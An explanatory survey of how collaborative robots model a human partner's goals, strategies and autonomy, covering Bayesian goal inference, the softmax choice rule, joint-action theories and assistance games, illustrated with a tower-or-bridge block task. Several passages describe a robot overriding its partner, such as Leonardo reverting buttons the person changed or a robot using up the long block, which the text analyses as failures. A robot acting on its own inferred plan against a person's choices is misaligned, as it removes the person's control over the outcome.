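# How a cooperating robot can model its partner's intentions, strategy and autonomy

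## What a cooperating robot must model besides its next action

Human-robot collaboration is the study and design of robots that work with people on a shared task in a shared space, with robots and people adjusting to each other. It draws on the mathematics of planning under uncertainty and on research into how people act together. Such a robot needs a partner model, the part of its software that estimates the person's goals and predicts their actions.

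A robot that merely complies needs almost no model of its partner, but one that contributes moves of its own needs a much fuller one. Bütepage and Kragic (2017), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, sorted interactions by how much each side depends on the other. Under instruction, the person decides and the robot follows. In cooperation, the two split the job and work independently; when cooking, for example, one makes the sauce and the other prepares the vegetables. In collaboration, each keeps track of the other's needs and might cut onions for both. Bütepage and Kragic criticized most research on physical interaction at the time for assuming instruction or cooperation.

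### A tower or a bridge

A person and a robot sit at a table with four cubes and one long block, and they have no fixed order of turns. The person wants to build either a tower or a bridge but has not said which. The tower is a stack of all four cubes. The bridge is two cubes a little way apart with the long block across them. The first cube placed could be the start of either.

Suppose a person sets down a cube to start a bridge, and the robot, expecting a tower, places a second cube squarely on top. That would be the best move for a tower, but the person now has to lift the cube off. A steadier gripper or a faster planner would not have helped, because the robot misjudged the goal. Different goals commonly share steps outside toy examples too. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) point out that a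 chair and a stool are assembled in much the same way, and that pancakes begin like muffins.

A robot that knows the goal can still misjudge who will take the next step. Suppose the robot and the person are both building the bridge, one cube is in place, and the person draws back to let the robot place the other. If the robot's software predicts that the person will lead, both wait. If it predicts that the person will hold back when the person is about to lead, both reach for the long block at once. *Robots that Work in Collaboration with People* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) describes an early system that dealt with this by negotiation. Leonardo, a humanoid robot that pressed buttons together with a person, pointed to itself to offer to take a step and gestured for help when it could not reach a button. If the person pressed a button while the robot was busy with another, the robot checked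 the task again and could cross that step off its list.

The most serious mistake involves the long block. The robot, fairly sure that the person wants a tower, lays the block flat as a footing and stacks two cubes on it. This makes the tower steadier, but the long block is the only piece that can span the gap in the bridge. If the person wanted the bridge, it can't be built until somebody takes the tower apart, whereas the misplaced cube wasted only one move. The robot also does harm if the person had not yet decided what to build, because it has removed the choice.

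A cooperating robot therefore has to model four things: what its partner wants, how the partner is pursuing it, how the partner will respond to the robot's actions, and what the partner will still be able to do afterwards. The robot can model one of these accurately and still get the others wrong.

### Goals, intentions and policies

| Term | Meaning | At the block table |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome that the partner wants to bring about | A standing bridge |
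| Plan | Steps towards a goal, often with gaps | Two cubes apart, then the long block; who places which is still open |
| Intention | A goal to which the partner is committed, with the partial plan for reaching it | The person has settled on the bridge and starts again when a cube falls |
| Strategy | The partner's way of pursuing a goal, including how the partner responds to the robot | Set one cube, then wait for the robot to match it |
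| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation | With one cube down: probably a second beside it, occasionally a pause |
| Belief | A probability distribution over what an agent cannot observe | The robot's estimate that the bridge is somewhat likelier than the tower |

Goals come first because movements are a poor guide to what someone is doing. In a companion paper, *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, Hoffman and Breazeal describe a person who opens a door with the right hand and then with the left. Observers count both as the same action, but they count opening a tap as a different one, even though it may look very similar to opening the door.

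An intention is a goal that a person is committed to, and that commitment makes the person easier to predict. Hoffman and Breazeal programmed a version of commitment into the robot's task list. If the goal was to have a button lit, the robot skipped the step when the button was already lit and pressed again when a press failed. Similarly, a person who intends to build the bridge will put a toppled cube back, while someone idly trying things out may not.

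A plan that is only a list of steps doesn't specify what to do if a cube topples. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) instead uses policies, which map every situation to an action, because action sequences rarely run as expected. The paper's basic policy picks one action per state. A model of a person works better if it assigns a probability to each possible action, because people vary and make mistakes.

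A partner can pursue the same goal in many ways, so Ghose and colleagues give each goal a "policy bank" of realistic strategies, such as the different orders in which a cook might add the ingredients of an omelette. They calculate how likely an action is under a goal by averaging its probability across the policies in that goal's bank, with equal weight. Without these alternatives, a robot that had only seen bridges begun from the left would count a cube placed on the right as evidence that its partner was building a tower.

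Ghose and colleagues also assume that the person keeps one goal throughout an interaction. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which concerns a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, indexes the goal by time, so it can change from one moment to the next. Assuming a fixed goal seems fair for someone following a recipe, but it is a bad assumption for a child playing with blocks.

### A decision process with a hidden goal

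Most of the models in this field rest on the Markov decision process (MDP) or its partially observable form (POMDP). In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues:

MDP = (S, A, T, R)  POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

S is the set of states, here the possible arrangements of the blocks. A is the set of actions, such as placing a cube, handing one over or waiting. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Outcomes are uncertain because, for example, a cube may topple. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight.

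The partially observable form adds a set of observations, Ω, and a function, O, that gives the probability of each observation after an action and its result. Kaelbling and colleagues were thinking of a robot lost in an office building. At the block table the robot can see every block, but the problem is still partially observable because the person's goal is a latent variable, which affects behaviour but which the robot can only infer. The usual approach is to treat the goal as a hidden part of the state and the person's moves as evidence about it.

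The robot then plans from its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how a belief is updated with a corridor of four cells, where the third from the left is the destination and the robot can recognise it. The robot starts in one of the other three cells, with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise carries it west, and it does not see the destination. The probabilities for the four cells, from left to right, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The robot has learned something from not seeing the destination, and it can learn in the same way when a person passes over an obvious chance to stack a cube.

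This framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most do both. If the robot slides the long block towards the person, it helps with building a bridge and also tests whether the person wants one.

Two of the four questions fit this formalism less well. When the process describes only the robot's actions, the person's responses are part of T, so an error in the robot's model of the person is also an error in its model of how the world changes. The process also leaves out what the person can still do afterwards, unless the reward depends on it. If R rewards only a finished tower, the robot incurs no penalty for using the long block as a footing, even if that limits what the person can do later.

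### The softmax choice rule

To get from a goal to a prediction, the model needs a rule for how people choose. The standard one is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in state s. Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g, meaning its immediate reward plus the expected later reward. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely choices follow value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the rule as ranging from completely random choice at β = 0 to the best choice every time as β goes to infinity. When a person is choosing between two actions whose values differ by one unit, the probability of choosing the better one is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

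Two arguments support using the exponential. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a choice axiom by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which implies that the chance of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Setting desirability to the exponential of reward gives the softmax rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the rule by entropy. Among all distributions that achieve a given expected reward, softmax has the highest entropy, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions about the person.

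People do not quite choose as softmax predicts, though. Bobu and colleagues asked participants online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first. Softmax treats each copy as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The group had just 37 people, but the flaw is also clear from the formula. A robot that counts twenty slightly different spots for a cube as twenty options will make the same error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) addresses this by merging placements that differ only by shifting or turning the whole structure.

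The parameter β enters the formula only multiplied by Q, so doubling all the values and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. The robot therefore can't distinguish a partner who has strong preferences but often makes mistakes from one who has weak preferences but chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on training AI models from people's judgements, notes that estimating β requires a known reward to calibrate against.

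A single fixed β also treats human error as uniform noise and leaves no room for systematic bias, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) adds that simple algorithms often overestimate how rational a collaborator will be, and it lets β vary with the state. A robot with β set too high takes a slip of the hand as strong evidence about the person's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a mixed model in which people sometimes act from habit and otherwise choose by softmax. If β depends on the state in that model, the robot has an incentive to bring about states in which people choose well, perhaps by clearing the table.

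Even a person who always chooses the best action can have to work with a robot that misunderstands their strategy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a four-block structure in which two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the last. There are two candidate shapes: one needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, and the other needs one beside it and one on top. The person wants both blocks beside the stack, but the robot starts out giving the other shape a probability of more than two-thirds. Its software also treats the person as an expert working alone.

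Suppose the person puts a block at the side. That is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape, so it is weak evidence. If the robot's probability for the person's shape was b, it rises to at most 2b/(1 + b), which takes 0.30 to about 0.46. That is still under half, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, making the same wrong shape. Raising β does not help. This result comes from a proof with simulations, without human participants, and it leaves out cruder options such as putting a block far from the rest. It shows that the trap exists but does not measure how often people would fall into it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot model a person who picks moves partly for what they will convey to the robot.

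### The partner's autonomy and the robot's

In that game, the person understands everything and plays perfectly but still cannot get the shape. The person has lost autonomy, the capacity to choose outcomes and bring them about by one's own actions. The robot's autonomy is how much it decides and does without instruction. These are different quantities, and one can increase without the other decreasing.

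A small survey is evidence against this, at least for how people feel. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much sense of agency, or feeling of control over their actions and the consequences, each would leave them. Participants rated direct remote control highest, followed by a robot that learns from the user's demonstrations, even though it then acts by itself. On a five-point scale, autonomous action lowered the ratings by an estimated 0.87 points, while involving a third party, such as a manufacturer's program or a remote operator, lowered them by 2.0. The participants were all between 18 and 34 and rated robots they had never used, so the sizes of these effects deserve little weight. Still, based on the order of the ratings, who determined the robot's behavior seems to matter more than whether it acts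 unprompted.

Feeling in control is also different from being able to do something. The review *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) covers 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI), only 58 of which explicitly define agency or autonomy. It distinguishes material autonomy, what a person can bring about, from the experience of autonomy. The two can differ even in simple settings. In two of the reviewed studies, electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could respond to an event. People felt more strongly that the action was theirs when the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, though it still came before their own response.

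Bennett and colleagues also distinguish deciding what to do from carrying it out. A person might pick the bridge and then watch the robot build it, or place blocks where the robot points without having chosen what to build. Several of the papers they reviewed suggest that people have less agency when they help make a decision but don't help carry it out, for instance in supported living, where doing things for oneself helps to sustain a sense of self.

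At the block table, a robot could ask permission before every move and, with the person's consent, put the long block under the tower. The person would feel in charge but could no longer build the bridge. In another case, the robot could place two cubes a bridge's width apart without asking. The person could then finish the bridge in one move or still easily build the tower, yet may feel pushed aside. We couldn't detect the harm in the first case with a questionnaire about how the person feels, or in the second by counting what the person can still build.

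## What theories of joint action require of each partner

Two people who walk down the same street at the same speed may or may not be walking together. Philosophers have tried for about four decades to explain the difference, and computer scientists took up the question around 1990 because they wanted programs that could work in teams. Roboticists drew many of the requirements for a cooperating robot from this work. One requirement resembles an ethical rule, because on the most influential account a partner who overrides the other's choices is not cooperating.

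### Shared cooperative activity

The philosopher Michael Bratman published that account in 1992. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features that define such activity for Bratman: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

Suppose the person and the robot at the block table have agreed to build the bridge. Mutual responsiveness means each adjusts to the other, so if the person sets the first cube further left than expected, the robot moves its own cube left too. Commitment to the joint activity means both intend to build the bridge together, possibly for different reasons. Commitment to mutual support means each is ready to help with the other's part, for example by steadying a cube while the person lowers the long block. Bratman imagined duet singers who follow each other's timing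 but would not help if the other faltered. They sing together intentionally, but he did not count that as cooperation.

Bratman builds all this out of ordinary individual intentions. Each partner intends that they build the bridge, and that they do so because of both partners' intentions and through subplans that mesh. All of this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh when the partners can carry out all of them together, even if the subplans differ. A plan to start from the left meshes with a plan to use the red cubes first, but a plan to use the long block as a span conflicts with a plan to use it as a footing. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains that Bratman later derived mesh from responsiveness, meaning that partners intend to act by adjusting their subplans to each other. A robot that follows the later version has to keep checking the plans for conflicts.

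The phrase "because of both partners' intentions" rules out force. Suppose two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to force the other into the trunk of a car at gunpoint. This plan works whether or not the victim wants to go, so Bratman does not consider it a basis for cooperation. A robot can bypass its partner's intentions even while the partner keeps acting, which answers the objection that the example proves little because someone locked in a trunk isn't acting at all, let alone acting jointly. If the robot has settled on a tower and would steer the blocks into one whatever the person did, the person can keep placing cubes and still have no say in the result.

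This makes respect for the partner's choices part of what cooperation is, and it suggests testing whether the robot's plan would change if the person's intention changed. A robot that fails this test isn't cooperating, even if the person happens to want the tower it is building. The test gives less protection to someone who hasn't yet decided between the tower and the bridge, because there is no intention for the robot to track. In that case, Bratman's conditions imply at most that the robot shouldn't choose alone, since the choice of structure is a part of the plan that the two still have to fill in.

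### Joint intentions and the duty to tell

Partners also need to know what to do when one of them learns something the other doesn't know. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate through signs and rules, with a convoy, which acts more like a single agent. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which presents the formal theory, first describes how a convoy can fall apart. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also break up when both drivers mean well. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

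Levesque and colleagues fix this with what they call a weak goal. One partner has a weak goal of reaching an outcome p, relative to the other partner, in any of these situations:

- The partner does not believe that p has been reached and wants to reach it.
- The partner believes that p has been reached and wants both of them to know it.
- The partner believes that p can never be reached and wants both of them to know that.

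Joint commitment, or a joint persistent goal (JPG), then has the following form:

JPG(p) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL[MB(p) ∨ MB(never p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB stands for mutual belief, which means that each partner believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The partners mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it to be true (MG). They keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal (WMG) until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, that p is impossible, or that q, their reason for wanting p, no longer holds. Neither partner can drop the goal just because it suspects the other has.

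Suppose the robot's camera shows that the long block on the table has split. The robot can give up on the bridge, but it then becomes committed to letting the person know. If it just stopped moving, the person might wait for it or think it was leaving the rest to them. Likewise, a person who decides that a tower is high enough must tell the robot.

Joint intention also requires the partners to mutually believe, while acting, that they are acting together. Levesque and colleagues infer from this that partners will signal when they are ready and whose turn it is. They also infer that a partner who sees the other in difficulty will want to redo a finished part to get the whole task right, and that neither partner will intentionally make the other's part impossible.

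This last rule would not save the bridge, because rules that operate on the robot's beliefs can't protect the partner when those beliefs are wrong. The robot lays the long block flat as a footing because it thinks the person wants a tower, and if the person did, the robot would not be obstructing anything. The two also have no joint commitment to a bridge, because the person never said which structure they wanted.

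Mutual belief is also a demanding requirement. Levesque and colleagues assume that the partners can always reach it eventually, and they accept that suspicion at any level rules out joint commitment, even if one partner only believes that the other thinks it is suspicious. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that joint behavior can occur without common belief in the standard sense, and they propose weaker variants. This helps a robot with a noisy camera, which could never verify an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

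### Intending that the partner succeeds

The convoy theory gives partners a reason to avoid blocking each other, but it explains less about how two half-finished plans fit together. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with a model called SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the other's full recipe, but they can't both use the same pan at once.

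To have a collaborative plan in this model, a group needs mutual belief in a recipe, which may be partial, and individual or shared plans for its steps. Each member must also intend that the whole action be done and that the others succeed in their parts. Such intentions differ from the usual intention to do something oneself. Grosz and an earlier co-author tried to do without them in a 1990 version, which Grosz and Kraus criticize for not accounting for an agent's commitment to the success of a partner's actions. If Kate intends that Dan's lasagna succeed, she has reason to pass him the pan and to avoid choosing an appetizer that would keep it in use.

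The long block plays the same role in the block-table example as the pan does in the cooking example. If the plan so far is only to build something together, the recipe is incomplete and nobody has assigned the long block a use. A robot that intends its partner to succeed then has a reason to leave the block alone until the two have settled on a structure. SharedPlans handles this case better than joint intentions do, because it treats an unfinished plan as normal. The robot still has to know that a bridge is one way of finishing the plan. Designers also need to distinguish between levels of help, because a robot could satisfy the intention that its partner succeed by placing every block itself.

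Grosz and Kraus meant their definitions as a specification for designing agents, and did not expect anyone to run them directly through a theorem prover. Roboticists have also largely used this body of work as a design specification.

### Specifications for robots

*Working Collaboratively with Humanoid Robots*, by Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues, describes an early attempt to apply ideas from Bratman, Cohen and Grosz to a robot. Leonardo, a button-pressing humanoid, used visible signals to establish mutual belief with its human partner. It glanced at a button that the person had pressed and nodded briefly when it judged a step complete. Breazeal and colleagues reported from a few early experiments that these cues made collaboration more efficient, but they had not yet run the planned comparison with a version of the robot without them.

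The same system shows how a robot acts when it is committed to a goal and does not doubt it. If the person changed a button in a way that conflicted with the goal the robot perceived, the robot changed it back. This is reasonable when the person has made a mistake. At the block table, though, if a person took a cube off the tower to start a bridge, the robot would put it back. A person's move against the plan is evidence that the robot has the wrong plan, and the robot will never learn from that evidence if it treats the move only as damage.

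Alami, Clodic and colleagues adapted joint intention theory to a robot's control software in *Task planning for Human-Robot Interaction*. For each active goal, a software component tracks progress and estimates how committed the person still is. The robot plans for both partners, which lets it check whether the task is feasible, divide the work and explain a possible course of action. The planner scores each action for each partner by how difficult and how pleasant it is, and can add penalties for sequences that a person would find unacceptable. The team intended to test the approach on Rackham, a museum guide robot that would notice when a visitor lagged behind or lost interest. The version of Rackham then running in a Toulouse museum did not reason explicitly about human behavior.

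*Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines what the robot and the person have to know about each other. It uses a task much like the tower, in which a person and a robot stack four blocks in order and top them with a pyramid. The paper adopts six conditions that the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie had set for two agents who share an intention in the situation at hand. The table applies them to a bridge that the partners have already agreed on.

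| What each partner does | What this means for the robot at the block table |
|---|---|
| Represents its own actions and predicts their effects | It predicts where its cube will come to rest |
| Represents the partner's actions, goals and intentions, and their effects | It predicts that the person will reach for the long block next |
| Represents how each affects what the other is doing, and adjusts | It moves its arm out of the person's way |
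| Represents at least part of the plan leading to the joint goal | It has the two supports going up before the span |
| Predicts the joint effects of both partners' actions | It predicts how wide a gap the two cubes will leave |
| Uses those joint predictions to track progress and choose its next move, including help | It moves its own cube inwards if the gap will be too wide for the block |

Adjusting to the partner and adjusting to the joint goal can lead to different actions. If the person drops a block on the robot's side of the table, a robot that adjusts only to the partner puts the block back within the person's reach. A robot that adjusts to the joint goal places it on the stack, which finishes the stack sooner but takes over a step that belonged to the person.

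To meet the conditions, the robot has to keep separate models of what it knows and what the person knows, and work out what the person can see, such as a part of the table hidden from its own camera. The person also needs to understand the robot, which is hard because people have poor intuitions about what a robot perceives and tend to overestimate how much it understands. Even if the robot correctly guesses that the person wants the bridge, the person may not know this and may hold on to the long block to keep it safe. Clodic and colleagues call this common-ground uncertainty.

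The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a joint commitment gives each partner obligations to the other and a right to the other's performance. Clodic and colleagues ask how a robot and a person could express such a commitment, check that it still holds, and end it, but they leave these questions open.

### Team players and coactive design

Researchers who study automation in workplaces reached similar requirements by watching teams struggle with machines. In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The list starts with a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to keep coordination from breaking down. An agent also has to model the others' intentions, be predictable and open to direction, show its own status and read that of others, negotiate goals, help manage attention and limit the effort that coordination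 takes. A robot that announced each cube and waited for a reply would keep its partner informed, but the exchanges could take so much effort that the partner might prefer to build alone.

Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, trace the trouble to a habit, going back to the 1950s, of dividing tasks by whether people or machines do them better. Handing a task to a machine changes the remaining work. They compare this to washing dishes with a five-year-old, where the adult washes less but has to watch the child. In an experiment they describe, students played a version of Blocks World, a block-moving game, with software teammates. Giving a teammate more autonomy did not always improve the team's performance, and it sometimes made the teammate harder to follow and coordination breakdowns more frequent.

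Some of these researchers developed coactive design, which starts from how the partners depend on each other and requires each to be observable, predictable and directable. At the block table, an observable robot shows which structure it expects, perhaps by hovering over the spot where the second support would go. A predictable robot takes cubes in a regular order, so the person can plan around it. A directable robot leaves the long block when the person tells it to. All three apply to the person as well, so the robot must be able to read the person's moves and ask for a change.

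Directability makes up for a weakness in the theories of commitment. A robot that has misread the goal will follow every rule about support and non-obstruction while working toward the wrong goal. The person can correct it with an instruction, even if the robot hasn't detected its own error. But the person has to notice the error in time, so directability is of little use without observability.

### The case against modeling minds

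Clodic and colleagues call the philosophical accounts "cognitively demanding", and small children's cooperation is hard to reconcile with such accounts. They cite work by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues in which children of 12 to 15 months begin to understand that an adult holds a block tower steady while the child places the blocks. Children usually don't pass standard tests of understanding other people's false beliefs until about age four. If toddlers can build a tower with someone, joint action may need much less than common knowledge of interlocking intentions.

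In 2010, Cordula Vesper and colleagues proposed a minimal architecture for joint action. In it, an agent must represent its own task, the goal, and the fact that it can't reach the goal alone, but it need not represent its partner's task. The agent also monitors and predicts what happens, and it uses coordination smoothers, which are changes to its own behavior that make coordination simpler. For example, people exaggerate a movement or make it less variable. A robot could lift every cube in the same high arc so that the person can see early where the cube is going.

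Some of the experiments that Clodic and colleagues review support this leaner view. People in adjacent rocking chairs drift into the same rhythm, even when the chairs have different natural tempos. But such coordination does not by itself ensure that anyone's actions serve a joint goal. Other studies in the review found that people represent a partner's task almost automatically, even when they would do better to ignore it. The minimal architecture may describe the least that joint action requires, but people seem to use more than that minimum. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) avoids the dispute over mental states by defining acting jointly through a collective goal, without specifying which states of the agents produce it.

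Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, goes further and questions whether hidden mental states are the right foundation for modeling a partner. Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behavior by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. Jung finds three assumptions behind its use in robotics: that meaning travels from an inner state to outward behavior, that understanding others means inferring those states, and that a passive observer has enough information to infer them. Drawing on sociologists' studies of conversation, he argues that partners settle what an action means by how they respond to it. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person greets back. A robot should therefore treat each of its actions as a hypothesis about the situation, watch how the person responds, and repair the exchange if the response is unexpected.

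Much of this is compatible with a model of hidden goals, since a robot that plans from a belief about those goals can already probe its partner. Jung cites 2016 work on autonomous cars as modeling social dynamics instead of internal states, but those cars predicted a driver's response with a reward function fitted to human driving, which amounts to a model of what the driver wants. Jung presents no experiment of his own. He grants that theory of mind has value for robotics, but claims that robots built on it will plateau in the social situations they can handle.

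His argument is hardest to answer when the person has not made up their mind. Suppose the robot slides the long block forward and the person, who had no plan, picks it up and starts a bridge. A robot whose model can only infer existing goals, such as one with a belief over "tower" and "bridge", would conclude that the person had wanted a bridge all along. It would miss that the goal formed during the exchange, partly because of its own move.

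Which approach suits a task depends largely on whether the partner responds in time to correct a mistake. In a handover, a greeting or an encounter in a corridor, each side reacts within moments and a wrong move does little harm, so a robot that responds well and repairs mistakes quickly may need almost no model of what the person is thinking. Jung's argument and the minimal architecture are convincing in these cases. They are much less convincing for the long block, because the person may not react until a tower is standing on it. Predicting a plausible next action doesn't help either, because laying a footing is a plausible use of a long block. The robot can recognize the mistake only by considering what its partner might be trying to build.

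## Inferring the partner's intention

To work out what a partner might be building, a robot needs a list of possible goals and a way to update the probability of each as the partner acts. Most systems use Bayes' rule for the update. The rule is simple, and most problems come from the two inputs designers choose, which are the list of goals and the assumption about how a person with a given goal chooses moves.

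### Updating a belief about the goal

Bayesian goal inference starts with a set of candidate goals and a prior, the probability the robot gives each goal before it sees the next move. For each goal, the robot then calculates how probable the observed move would be if the person had that goal, usually with the softmax rule. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the revised probability of each goal:

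P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) · P(g′)

The sum runs over all candidate goals g′. Suppose one cube is on the block table and the robot thinks the person is probably building a tower, perhaps because they have built towers before. The person then places a second cube a little way from the first. Someone building a bridge would usually do this, though someone building a tower might occasionally do it to keep the cube handy.

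| | Tower | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of this move under the goal | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Posterior (product divided by 0.34) | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters. The move is seven times as likely under the bridge as under the tower, so the odds on the bridge rise from 2:3 to 14:3. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next move. If the person now reaches for a third cube instead of the long block, a move with a probability of 0.5 under the tower and 0.2 under the bridge, the probability of the bridge falls to 0.65.

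The robot also has to decide when to act on its belief. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper in a simulated grid world watches another agent and tries to work out which two colored blocks that agent wants to put together. If the helper waits too long, there is little left to help with, but if it commits early to the wrong pair, it loses a lot of time before it changes course. At the block table, a belief of 0.82 is probably high enough for placing a cube that the person can easily move, but it is far too low for using up the long block.

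### Tests with human partners

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) used an online game to test whether this kind of inference helps real people. A participant and a virtual robot moved around a screen with five or six tasks on it. Either could do some of the tasks alone by reaching them, but the others needed both there at once. They had to finish everything as fast as possible without communicating. The participant clicked on a task and an avatar travelled there along a curved path.

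At each step, the robot calculated how likely the avatar's new position would be if it were heading to each task, using a softmax rule that favored positions closer to that task. It took the most likely task as the person's next goal and then recomputed the fastest way to divide the remaining tasks. Liu and colleagues compared this predictive robot with a reactive one, which replanned only after the person had reached a task, and a fixed one, which kept to its first plan unless that plan became impossible. Each of the 196 participants worked with all three types over 45 rounds. For about half of them, the predictive robot inferred the goal from the avatar's motion. For the others, it received the goal as soon as the participant clicked, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of inference errors.

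| Comparison | Time per round | Rating on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot against fixed | 0.52 s faster | +0.72 |
| Predictive robot that inferred the goal, against reactive | 0.47 s faster | +0.91 |
| Predictive robot that knew the goal, against reactive | 0.69 s faster | +1.44 |

The ratings combine questions about fluency, contribution, trust, capability and how well the robot perceived the person's goals. Participants' preference for the inferring robot also grew as they played more rounds. The robot achieved these results even though its inference of the person's goal was wrong about 27% of the time. The partners also got in each other's way less, going for the same one-person task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive robot and 8.6% with the inferring one.

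The setting favored inference in two ways. Liu and colleagues picked layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, and their software drew the avatar's path, so the robot never had to read real human movement. More importantly, wrong guesses did little harm, because somebody had to do every task on the screen anyway and the robot could correct its guess a moment later. The experiment is good evidence that acting on a rough guess about a partner's next step works better than waiting to see it, at least when the robot can correct the guess.

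### When watching is not enough

In the four-block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot places the last block and cannot correct its move afterwards. The person wants both remaining blocks beside the stack, but the robot assigns a higher probability to a shape with one block beside the stack and one on top. It builds that shape even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Let b be the robot's prior probability for the shape that the person wants. The robot expects an expert who works alone and always makes a good move. Such an expert would put a block at the side with probability 1 for the person's shape, and with probability ½ for the rival shape, where the top is equally good. After the person puts a block at the side, the posterior for the person's shape is:

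b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot's prior of 0.25 for the right shape rises to only 0.40. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one, so the robot expects 0.8 points from putting the last block at the side and 1.2 from putting it on top. It therefore puts the block on top. Starting on top would not have helped the person either. The person can avoid the rival shape only if the robot's prior for the right shape is at least one-third, which brings the posterior to at least one-half.

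Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling because a more careful person can't push the belief past it. In general, if the person's goal has k good moves and the rival has m, including all of the person's, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). The robot learns little from watching when the two goals call for nearly the same actions, and nothing when they have the same good moves, which is why the first block in the game is uninformative. If the rival shape had ten good moves instead of two, a prior of 0.25 could rise to 0.77, because someone who wanted the rival shape would rarely have picked that particular move.

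The result here would be the same whichever shape the person intended, so the robot takes away the person's control without overriding any command, and it fails the test drawn from Bratman's account. A poor model of intention is enough to cause this, even if the robot's only objective is to give the person what they want.

The trap depends on the robot acting after a single observation. If the partner could make a second, equally informative move before the robot's turn, the robot's belief would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 and it would build the right shape. The partner could also correct the robot by speaking or pushing its arm away, but the game includes neither option.

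### Assistance games

The robot in the four-block game assumes that the person takes no account of it. An assistance game drops that assumption by treating the two as players with the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do, normally on the assumption that they act as an expert would alone. The cooperative version is a game with these parts:

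Assistance game = (S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ)

- S is the set of states, and A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of the next state, given what both do.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. Only the human observes the actual goal, θ.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, and both players receive it.
- P₀ is the starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know.
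- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, so it avoids the mistake of adopting an inferred goal as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning might infer that the person wants coffee. It should then help the person get coffee rather than want coffee itself.

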